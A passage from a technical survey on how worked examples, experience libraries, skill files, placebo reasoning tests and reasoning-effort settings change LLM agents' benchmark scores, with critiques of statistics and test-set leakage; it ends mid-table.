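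The database began with a few trajectories written by people. After the agent had worked through the training tasks, its success rate on separate test tasks rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld. It rose from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining things to make new ones, and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries a database. According to Sarukkai and colleagues, the original agent would have needed two or three attempts per task to do as well. The gain on ALFWorld was also larger than that from replacing GPT-4o mini with the bigger GPT-4o. The software always inserts the k closest examples, so a larger database helps mainly by offering closer matches.

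Repeated runs of the same procedure gave noticeably different results. Early successes become examples for later attempts, so a chance difference at the start can grow. Sarukkai and colleagues dealt with this by growing several databases in parallel and periodically replacing the worst with a copy of the best. They also scored each trajectory by what happened when the agent used it:

Q(τ) = Σ o_i f_i(τ) / Σ f_i(τ).

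The sums run over the training tasks for which the software retrieved τ. o_i is 1 if task i succeeded, and f_i(τ) is the number of times the software retrieved τ during that task. A trajectory retrieved four times in a successful attempt and six times in a failed one scores 0.4. Some successful trajectories score badly because they contain poor decisions that did no harm the first time but mislead an agent that copies them. A trajectory can also score badly because the software retrieved it mostly during hard tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues reduce that problem by comparing only trajectories that solve the same training task and keeping the best one. With these additions, the agent reached 93% on ALFWorld.

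Synapse searches its memory only at the start of a task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADAMEM*, argue that guidance retrieved then goes out of date as the task proceeds. Their agent proposes an action and decides whether it needs help. If it does, it turns retrieved trajectories into a short strategy for the current step and chooses again. This improved on systems with a fixed memory by up to 13% on ALFWorld and 11% on WebShop in relative terms (a rise from 60% to about 68% would be a 13% gain). The agent also gets a second chance to choose its action and does more computation, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from searching at the right moment.

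### Libraries of lessons, and the best cycle

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, store short written lessons instead of trajectories. In each cycle, GPT-4.1 mini attempts a batch of tasks, GPT-5.2 reads the trajectories and writes lessons, and the software inserts the most relevant ones into later prompts. A lesson can be a fact about the environment (a "memory"), an if–then rule, a workflow for one type of task, or a method that applies across types. The agent collects experience on one set of tasks and is tested on another. The lessons supplement the worked examples already in its basic ReAct prompt.

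The same study reran several older systems with the same acting model. ExpeL combines general insights with similar successful trajectories, ReasoningBank keeps strategies drawn from successes and failures, and ACE maintains a running playbook. The table shows success rates for one attempt per task. In rows with two figures, the first is from the first library and the second is from the peak cycle.

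| Added to the ReAct prompt | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4% | 30% |
| Memories only | 83.6%, then 86.6% | 25%, then 36% |
| Workflows only | 89.6%, then 97.0% | 31%, then 34% |
| All four kinds of lesson | 86.6%, then 96.3% | 29%, then 42% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 95.5% | 33% |
| ACE | 93.3% | 36% |
| ReasoningBank | 85.8% | 26% |
| ExpeL | 85.1% | 18% |

On ALFWorld, the agent solved 28 more of the 134 tasks with the full library than with the basic prompt, far more than chance would explain. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote its own lessons, the success rate still rose from 79.1% to 97.0%, so GPT-5.2's greater ability was not the reason for the gain. An agent that wrote no reasoning also improved with lessons, from 73.1% to 92.5%. Without lessons, reasoning added only about two percentage points in this setup.

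The memories alone helped much less. Their improvement from 83.6% to 86.6% amounts to four tasks, which is smaller than the spread across six runs of the basic prompt without any library (74.6% to 79.1%). On WebShop, the first set of memories scored below the basic prompt, as did ReasoningBank and ExpeL. A true but irrelevant lesson takes up context and can mislead an agent.

The peak figures also overstate the method's gains. On WebShop the full library scored 29%, 36%, 34%, 35%, 36%, 36%, 32%, 38%, 37% and 42% over ten cycles. The average of 35.5% is 5.5 points above the basic prompt, while the peak is 12 points above it. From the second cycle on, the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Even if the library had stopped improving by then, the best of those nine scores would on average be about 4 points above the true success rate. Zhu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.017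 for the gain in WebShop success, but their test compares the basic prompt with the peak cycle and doesn't correct for selecting the best of ten cycles.

The peak was also the last cycle, so the library may have been improving. Testing the final library again on new tasks would help show whether it was. Choosing the peak matters little on ALFWorld, because the score rose in every cycle and had reached 94.0% by the second. The comparison with the older systems is less even, because each of those was evaluated only once and had no peak to choose.

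### Hundreds of demonstrations

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether several hundred examples help more than a few, using models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini, o1-preview and o1. The tasks were tic-tac-toe, chess, small crosswords, moving through a grid, an Atari shooting game and controlling a simulated cheetah. The prompt contained between 0 and 512 complete expert demonstrations, up to a million tokens in total, and no explanation of the rules. Each result is an average over 100 episodes whose starting positions differed from those in the demonstrations.

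In most cases the number of demonstrations made little difference. The models lost almost every chess game against a weakened chess program, no matter how many games by a much stronger version of the program they had in context. On the Atari game, one demonstration helped nearly every model slightly, and further ones did not help. On crosswords, o1-preview and o1 solved most puzzles with or without demonstrations, while o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental got worse with more demonstrations. A few models did improve steadily on a few tasks.

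The models could generally read what was in their context but had difficulty applying the demonstrations to new positions. In a control experiment, Ruoss and colleagues put a single demonstration in the prompt and asked each model to replay it from the same starting position. All except o1-mini did well.

The content of the demonstrations, which consist of states and actions without reasoning, probably explains much of the contrast with ALFWorld. A household trajectory contains a procedure that also works in the next household, such as picking up an object before heating it. A list of strong chess moves omits the reasons for them, and a new game soon reaches a position that is not in any of the examples. Newer models may benefit more from long demonstrations, so the 2024 results do not establish the limits of current models.

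### When the examples contain the test

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the same models through several scaffolds on nine benchmarks. For tau-bench's airline tasks, they used the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official code repository. The agent loads its demonstrations from a file. After runs that cost about $1,000, they had language models search the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. The search revealed that the file contained examples from the test set.

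Kapoor and colleagues excluded all of that agent's results. They point out that the scores alone would not have exposed the problem, and that partial overlap is enough to invalidate a test. The file came with the benchmark, so other testers could easily have used it in good faith.

The withdrawn runs are still in HAL's archive. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) lists their scores beside those of a tool-calling agent without the demonstrations. The figures cover 41 of the 50 airline tasks.

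| Model | Tool calling | Few-shot, with leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 50% |
| o3 | 49% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 24% |

Five models scored higher with the leaked examples and four scored lower. The average rose by only about two points, so a tester looking for suspiciously high scores would have missed the leak. The table does not isolate the leak's effect, because the two agents also differ in other parts of the scaffold. A cleaner test would run the few-shot agent twice, once with the leaked file and once with demonstrations of similar length from tasks outside the test set.

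In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models with each of the four agents that come with tau-bench, including the few-shot one. Changing the agent moved a model's average reward by up to 0.267, which is a difference of four tasks out of the 15 run for each combination of model and agent.

### Do examples harm reasoning models?

Evidence from agents is mixed on whether to leave worked examples out for reasoning models. Some prompting advice says to do so, for the plausible reason that these models already have their own way of working through a problem and an example may interfere with it.

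In the crossword test, o1-mini got worse with demonstrations, which fits the advice. But it was also the only model that struggled to replay a demonstration, so it may have had trouble with long inputs. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental also got worse, though it is not a reasoning model in the same sense as the o1 series. The two stronger o1 models changed little.

Of the four reasoning models in the last rows of the airline table, two scored higher with examples and two scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 lost 7 points, about three tasks, but DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, lost 16. With 41 tasks, the standard error of a single score near 40% is almost 8 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Because of this, the leak and the other differences between the scaffolds, the table is weak evidence for or against the advice.

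These models date from 2024 and 2025, so neither experiment shows whether the harm persists in reasoning models from 2026. A test of this would hold the scaffold and reasoning effort fixed, add or remove examples from outside the test set, and run enough tasks to detect a difference of a few points. A control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length as the examples would show whether any harm came from the examples or from the longer context.

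### Written skills and instruction files

Since 2025 developers have increasingly given agents written instructions in files instead of solved tasks. A skill is a folder with a file that explains how to do a certain kind of work, and the agent can open the file when needed. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests agents on 87 tasks with no skills, with skills selected by people, and with skills the agent writes for itself. For the self-written skills, one session writes the files and a fresh session attempts the task with only those files to help it.

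Other researchers have reported results on the same benchmark, though not always with the same version or agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives an average over all configurations. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026), which presents a method for improving skills automatically, averages five attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage-point change in pass rate compared with no skills.

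| Source of the figures | Self-written skills | Human-selected skills |
|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | −1.3 | +16.2 |
| *SkillsBench*, three agents | −8.1 to −11.5 | +18.2 to +24.8 |
| *Skill$^{\infty}$* | −2.6 | +10.9 |

Human-selected skills helped in every case and self-written ones never did, whereas self-generated trajectories succeeded on ALFWorld. This is probably because Sarukkai and colleagues kept only trajectories that had led to success, so every example had already been tested in the environment, while a skill that an agent writes before solving the task is untested. *Skill$^{\infty}$* gives some support to this explanation, because its automatically optimised skills reached 60.7%, against 56.4% for human-selected skills and 45.5% for none.

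These tests usually give the agent a few relevant skills. But a good skill helps only if the agent finds it and recognises that it applies, and *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) makes this harder in stages. The testers first require the agent to load the right skills, then let it decide whether to open them, and then mix in irrelevant ones. Pass rates drop substantially over these three settings, although the useful skills are available in all of them. In the hardest settings the agent has to search a collection of 34,000 skills.

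Instruction files for code repositories have shown less benefit. These files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describe a project's structure, test commands and coding conventions, and the agent reads them at the start of a session. Some are very short, such as the 21-line file for a bioinformatics library described in *Agent READMEs* (2025).

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several coding agents on SWE-bench and a new benchmark, and found that files such as AGENTS.md did not significantly increase the number of tasks solved. The agents followed the instructions in the files, and they tested their code and explored the repository more thoroughly. The files may have helped little because capable agents can find much of the same information by reading the code.

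*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares ways of supplying the information, including providing the full file at all times and giving a hint that lets the agent look up selected pages. It removes the original file from the repository in every condition so that the agent cannot find it another way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, lists both evaluations among the null or conflicting results on context files. A file may still have benefits that a pass rate does not measure, such as keeping code in a project's preferred style.

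### Teaching the format, teaching the rules and giving away answers

A worked example can raise an agent's score by showing how to write a command, by showing how the environment works, or by giving away part of the solution. Most comparisons change all three kinds of information at once. Testers can separate their effects by adding one kind at a time.

The first stage is to make sure that the agent without examples knows the format. Native tool calls mostly ensure this, and a count of invalid commands shows whether any problem remains. Zhu and colleagues' agent used tool calls and already had worked examples, so format can explain little of its 21-point gain on ALFWorld. But in LMAct, the software replaced sensible moves written in the wrong format with random legal ones, so a demonstration could help just by showing how to write a move.

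The next stage is to state the environment's rules in plain sentences, without a solved task. Some of the gains that Zhu and colleagues found clearly came from such rules. Nine of the 28 additional ALFWorld tasks involved examining an object under a lamp. In one failed attempt, the agent picked up a book from a bed and repeatedly tried to switch on a lamp on a desk elsewhere in the room. In WebShop, agents opened a tab with product details and then repeatedly pressed "Buy Now", which works only on the main product page. A tester who put these rules in the basic prompt could measure how much the other lessons add.

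The form of the information also matters. With isolated facts alone, the agent solved 11 of the 18 lamp tasks, only two more than with the basic prompt. The first library of workflows, which give the order of steps, raised that to 15. An agent that knows a rule may still fail to use it at the right moment, and a procedure helps with that.

The tester should add solved tasks only after that, and should first check them for overlap with the test. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing task identifiers and text. For near copies, the tester has to decide how similar is too similar. Zhu and colleagues' instructions for writing lessons include a check that rejects observations specific to a single task, such as the location of a particular book. *Skill Coverage* (2026) reports that the skills in SkillsBench came from public repositories, community marketplaces and partners, and that nobody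 wrote them as solution notes for individual tasks. They are therefore less likely to contain answers, though a skill chosen for a task can still cover its hardest step.

Splitting tasks by type is stricter than splitting them at random. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model to read an agent's attempts and write a better prompt for future tasks. To prevent the model from succeeding by memorising one good prompt for each type of task, they trained it on four ALFWorld types and tested it on the other two, cooling an object and placing two objects. In the test, the model had to draw its lessons from attempts at the new type. Across ALFWorld and a set of small grid-based games, the trained models beat an untrained one on most of the new types, which memorised prompts for the training types cannot easily explain. Testers can apply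 the same split to worked examples to see how much of the gain remains when every example comes from a different type of task.

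## Tests that replace parts of the prompt to find what does the work

When a tester deletes the thoughts from a worked example, the prompt loses their content, but it also becomes shorter and changes form. A placebo test separates these effects. The tester keeps the form of the prompt, replaces one ingredient with something uninformative, and checks whether the gain survives. For written thoughts this takes three success rates: S_none without thoughts, S_placebo with empty ones and S_real with real ones. The total effect of the thoughts is then

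S_real − S_none = (S_placebo − S_none) + (S_real − S_placebo).

S_placebo − S_none measures the effect of having thoughts of any kind, and S_real − S_placebo measures the effect of their content. A tester who measures only S_placebo and S_real may find them equal because real thoughts are no better than none.

### Placebos for single questions

Researchers first ran such tests on prompts for single questions. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) summarises the best-known results. Min, Lyu and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels barely hurt in-context learning. The examples in such a test might be film reviews marked positive or negative by coin toss. Wang, Min and colleagues found in 2023 that examples with invalid reasoning keep most of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues made a similar point that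 year in the title of their paper, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found that filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can replace reasoning.

One explanation is that examples often help by showing what kind of question to expect and what an answer looks like, and an example with a wrong label still shows both. Bad examples and irrelevant thoughts can harm agents more, because agents need exact commands and the right action changes as the task proceeds.

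### Twelve edits to the ReAct prompt

Verma and colleagues applied the method to agents in the spring of 2024. They took the original ReAct prompts and software for ALFWorld, which give the agent two worked examples of the same type as its task, and edited only the examples. They tested two GPT-3.5 models on the usual 134 tasks but, to save money, tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60, ten of each type.

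Verma and colleagues made six edits that changed the example's thoughts or added mistakes. They merged all the thoughts into one at the start of the example, and in a second version also replaced names with phrases such as "the object". As a placebo, they replaced every thought with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. In a fourth version, they reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. In the fifth, the example agent tries two impossible actions, such as putting down an apple it has not picked up, and the simulator returns "Nothing happens". The sixth adds a thought that explains each failure.

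The other six edits changed the solved tasks. Verma and colleagues replaced the names of objects and places with synonyms in one version, changed the goal location and added useless steps in another, and shortened the solution in a third so that the agent walks straight to the object. The other three versions contained one example of every task type, one example of the right type and one of another, or two examples of another type. The table gives success rates in percent.

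| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Same, without names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed thoughts | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failures with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
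| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| New goal location, useless steps | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One example of each type | 32 | Too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One example of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance depends on how similar the examples are to the task, not on the position or content of the thoughts. In their view, the model retrieves an approximate answer from its prompt instead of reasoning.

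The evidence on where to put the thoughts is fairly good. Moving them to the start raised the scores of both GPT-3.5 models by 17 to 19 points, roughly three standard errors. Kim and colleagues later got a compatible result with stronger models such as GPT-4o, where a prompt that asks for a plan only at the first step did about as well as ReAct or slightly better. But an agent that plans at the start is still reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps. Early planning is also easier in ALFWorld than in an environment that changes on its own.

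### Did the placebo thoughts work as well as real ones?

GPT-4's rise from 23.3% to 36.6% with placebo thoughts is a rise from 14 to 22 tasks out of 60. For samples this small, a suitable 95% interval for a success rate p̂ is the Wilson interval,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For 14 of 60 it runs from about 14% to 35%, and for 22 of 60 from about 26% to 49%. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained about three tasks out of 134, which is also well within chance.

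With placebo thoughts, Claude Opus's score fell by almost half, from 34 tasks to 18, a drop of about three standard errors. This is the only clear effect of placebo thoughts in the table, and it is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that content does not matter.

The 2024 experiment has no act-only condition. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), an expanded version by the same researchers, adds one, which makes the three-way calculation possible. The last two columns below are in percentage points.

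| Model | No thoughts | Placebo | Real thoughts | Effect of having thoughts | Effect of their content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 30% | 27.6% | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 41% | 50.7% | −3.0 | +9.7 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 36.6% | 26.7% | −33.4 | −9.9 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 30% | 56.6% | −13.3 | +26.6 |

Real thoughts beat act-only prompting for only two of the four models, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus. Both did worse with empty placebo thoughts than with no thoughts. The difference between real and empty thoughts is clearly larger than chance only for Claude Opus. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts than with either kind, so the ReAct format itself seems to have harmed its performance in this setup.

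This also casts doubt on the result for examples with failures, which Verma and colleagues treat as a weaker kind of guidance. The failure prompt they print has no thoughts, and GPT-4's score with it, 60% in the 2025 version, is much closer to the act-only score than to the ReAct score. Removing the thoughts may explain part of the improvement over ReAct.

Small discrepancies between the 2024 and 2025 versions make the GPT figures harder to interpret. GPT-3.5-Instruct scores 44.7% with ReAct in the 2024 version and 50.7% in the 2025 version, although its other scores are the same. The 2024 version attributes the GPT-4 results in its table to gpt-4-0613, whereas the 2025 version attributes them to the older gpt-4-0314 and gives new results for gpt-4-0613. Bhambri and colleagues' confidence intervals match a sample of 100 tasks for every model, so they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude Opus,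 which were tested on fewer tasks.

The 2024 experiment used only ALFWorld. The 2025 version adds WebShop, but every model completed less than 10% of its purchases with every prompt, compared with 40% in the original ReAct experiment. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen shopping requests resembled the examples less closely. A mismatch between the newer models and the old prompt could also explain the low scores. Differences between prompts are hard to detect when nearly every attempt fails. GPT-4 and Claude Opus each received 50 requests, so a score of 4% is two successful purchases.

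### Why examples of another task type fail

With two examples of another type, Claude Opus went from solving 34 tasks to solving 4, and no model exceeded 6.6%. This drop is much too large to be chance. The models needed something in the relevant examples, but that could have been a plan to copy or just the wording of a command.

Verma and colleagues list the examples they substituted for each type of task. Tasks about placing one object got examples about examining an object under a lamp, which do not use the command for putting an object down. Heating tasks got examples about placing an object, and cooling tasks got examples about placing two, so the agent never saw the heating or cooling command. Cleaning tasks got cooling examples, and lamp tasks got cleaning examples. The heating examples given for two-object tasks were the only ones that contained every kind of command the task required.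 For the other five types, the agent had to guess the exact wording of at least one command.

Other details support this explanation:

- After a thought, the next action was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of these actions may have been correctly worded but impossible at that moment.
- Every Claude model scored zero with the original prompt. Claude Opus needed an extra instruction to return a single action and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%.
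- In the 2025 version, GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the simulator could not interpret.

Models newer than those of 2024 have had the same problem. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ALFWorld scores for ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both models got stuck repeating malformed commands.

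The synonym test has a more basic flaw. In the prompt that Verma and colleagues print, replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" also changed the word "open". The example agent enters the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", and the simulated reply says that the refrigerator is now "oballpointpen". An agent that copied this command could not open anything, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall from 27.6% to 1.6% is poor evidence that it cannot cope with synonyms.

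Missing commands explain only some of the failures. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to place two objects after seeing examples of placing one. It fell from 18% to 0% when the model had to place an object after seeing examples of heating an object and then placing it. In both cases the examples contained all the necessary commands, so the model must also have had trouble adapting the procedure.

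The examples only need to be broadly similar to the task. Changing the goal location in an example or adding some useless steps made little difference for most models. Claude Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well with one relevant example as with two. These results are consistent with a model needing to see the right kind of procedure only once.

A better test would keep the examples of another type and add a short list of command forms, such as "heat [object] with [appliance]". If the score recovered, command wording was the main obstacle. The list should not contain the actions valid at each step, because that would give away much more. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an agent can in principle solve every ALFWorld task from the lists of valid actions, without reading the observations.

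### Replacing an agent's own thoughts

Verma and colleagues edited the thoughts in the examples and let the model write its own. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, instead replaced the reasoning the model had written just before an action. Their agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. Occasionally it receives a message that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. To work that out, the agent must combine the starting state with all the later messages.

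Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 points at which an agent had to act and completed each one with other text in place of the agent's reasoning. The table shows the share of attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule about locked files.

| Text before the action | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from a different attempt | 82% | 40% |
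| A correct table of all locks | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots gave the model as many tokens as real reasoning but almost none of the benefit. Even a correct table of the locks helped much less than reasoning, so the reasoning must do more than state the facts. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest it also connects the facts to what the agent may do next.

Further evidence came from swapping the reasoning within 114 pairs of situations that differed only in whether a certain file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. Given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 cases, even though that reasoning contradicted the record.

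The experiment shows that the content of a thought can determine the next action, although it used small models from one developer on an artificial task, with only 25 to 128 attempts per cell of the table. The content may matter more here than in ALFWorld because the agent has to work out the state of a lock, whereas in ALFWorld's simulated household it receives a description of most of what it needs at each step.

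Chen and Chen ran a related test in ALFWorld. Their agent proposes up to four actions, writes a note on each and then rates them. In the basic version, the note predicts what the environment would show after the action. Chen and Chen replaced only the notes. The table shows success rates on the 134 test tasks.

| Note on each proposed action | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 70.9% |
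| The model's prediction | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Predictions shuffled among the actions | 76.1% | Not tested |
| Purpose of the action | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Reminder of what the agent saw there before | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| True result of the action | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen did 14 points worse with shuffled predictions, which have the same form and length as the originals. The notes therefore had to be about the right action, but they did not have to be accurate. When Qwen followed a prediction about where to find an object it needed, the object was there only 32% of the time. Simple reminders, which predict nothing, gave two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the notes help because, when the model is choosing an action, they repeat what it already knows and would otherwise have to find in a long record.

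They also tested neutral text of the same length on 1,590 single decisions, and it changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. They did not test it on whole tasks, so the experiment does not fully rule out an effect of length there.

Placebos can also expose a misleading explanation of training gains. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) examines agents trained to predict the next observation. Agents trained on mismatched observations predicted less accurately but kept much of the improvement on tasks. The agents also considered more possible actions and repeated themselves less, which may be why they improved.

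### Replacing worked examples in newer systems

The finding that relevant examples matter has held up better than the finding about thoughts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested four systems that reuse past experience. They shuffled the steps in the stored trajectories, inserted trajectories from unrelated tasks, or emptied the trajectories and kept only the introductory sentence. Empty and unrelated trajectories lowered scores on most tasks, including ALFWorld, about as much as removing the trajectories did. The pattern was similar for GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

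Questions that need facts from several documents were an exception. With Qwen3-32B, the normal system answered 62 of 100 questions correctly on one set and 48 of 100 on another, compared with 63 and 47 when it was given unrelated trajectories. Zhao and colleagues attribute the similar scores to knowledge the model already has. The result also shows that an agent's need for relevant examples depends on the task.

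Written summaries of experience gave different results from trajectories. Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a system that supplies only summaries, on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Removing the summaries lowered the success rate, but replacing them with irrelevant statements or strings of symbols made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. The gain therefore depended little on what the summaries said, much as it persisted with random labels. This can't be true of all written lessons, because Zhu and colleagues got much larger gains on ALFWorld from workflows than from isolated facts.

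*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests a placebo on coding agents and reports no benefit from it. Three models received a passage about dumplings, sunny weather and a cat on a sofa in place of notes from earlier coding work. Over 444 attempts each, they solved between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks than with no added text, and all three differences could be due to chance. The real notes did help, so their content must account for the gain, unless the difference in length between the notes and the passage played a part.

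## Models trained to reason: tests that vary how much they think

Most of the experiments so far changed what the prompt asked a model to write. Reasoning models reason without being asked, so telling them to think step by step is partly redundant. The tester can still choose an effort level or a limit on reasoning tokens, and decide whether the model sees its earlier reasoning after a tool call.

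Researchers at the Wharton School measured how much the instruction to think step by step still helps models answer single questions. They did not test agents. Ordinary models improved slightly on average, but their answers varied more, and they sometimes got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. The instruction changed little for many recent ordinary models because they already reasoned without it. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took considerably more time and tokens. The instruction could matter more for an agent, because it may also affect when the agent stops to check a result.

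### What an effort setting controls

Most developers offer effort as a few named levels, such as low, medium and high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how these levels work differently from model to model. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. Qwen3's reasoning is cut off when it reaches its token budget. The developers of Kimi K3 penalised it during training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem.

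The same effort label can therefore mean different things for different models, so comparisons between levels are safest within a single model. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues set "high" to 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not publish the token budgets behind its levels. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data, notes that Kimi K3 treats a request for medium effort as high.

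### Higher reasoning in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues tested four models, each at a lower and a higher level of reasoning. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and o4-mini at low and high effort. The higher level gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

That count treats a tie the same as a loss of 22 percentage points. The leaderboards in the appendix show the size of each difference. They contain 43 such comparisons because they include some runs that the main analysis omits. Accuracy rose in 20, fell in 19 and stayed the same in four. The average change was a gain of about 0.8 points.

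| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Comparisons | Range of changes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Researches questions on the web | 33 | 3 | −4.3 to +6.5 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published results from code | 45 | 7 | −11.2 to +20.0 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using tools | 165 | 5 | −3.7 to +7.9 |
| Online Mind2Web | Operates live websites | 300 | 6 | −0.7 to +2.0 |
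| SciCode | Programs scientific methods | 65 | 5 | −3.0 to +3.1 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses scientific data | 102 | 5 | −0.9 to +7.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes software | 50 | 6 | −4.0 to +4.0 |
| Tau-bench airline | Serves airline customers | 50 | 3 | −22.0 to −4.0 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | 3 | −2.6 to +27.1 |

Most of these scores come from a single run, and many of the differences are only a few tasks. On USACO, o4-mini rose from 30.9% at low effort to 58.0% at high effort, a difference of about seven standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. Two other differences slightly exceed two standard errors: in one scaffold, o4-mini solved 16 of 45 CORE-Bench tasks instead of 7, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 16 of 50 airline tasks instead of 27. Chance alone would produce about two differences of that size among 43 comparisons.

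The results are good evidence that extra reasoning did not reliably help these models in these scaffolds, but much weaker evidence that it hurt performance. The clear gain came on contest problems, where the problem statement contains nearly everything the agent needs to know, so the agent can make progress by thinking.

The scaffold affects the comparison too. HAL's general-purpose agent makes a plan every four steps, so its runs without trained reasoning still included prompted planning. With that scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's airline score fell from 56% to 44% when reasoning was turned on. In Anthropic's test, extended thinking raised the same model's airline score by 8 points.

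### Effort curves for newer models

Tests on models from 2026 show larger and more regular gains. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, in which agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch. Claude Code running Fable 5.1 scored 86.9 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at max.

The score is a weighted share of the quality criteria that a spreadsheet meets. An unchanged starting file would score around 50, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. Going from low to max thinking gained 3.2 points, about a quarter of the points the agent missed at low. Grading noise probably does not explain this gain. When an AI judge regraded the same spreadsheets, scores varied by about 3 points each, or about 0.3 points when averaged over 101 tasks, if the errors are independent. But the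 agent made only one attempt per task, and the average could change by more than 0.3 points with a fresh set of attempts.

In *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort. The step from high to extra-high added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Some other models' scores fell, but by less than 2 points and within the margin of error. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), another test of tool-using agents, reports that higher effort raised task completion for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.

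Sun and colleagues tested eight models on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, with the prompt and scaffold fixed for each model and benchmark. The table shows success rates in percent at the lowest level with reasoning on and at the highest level tested.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
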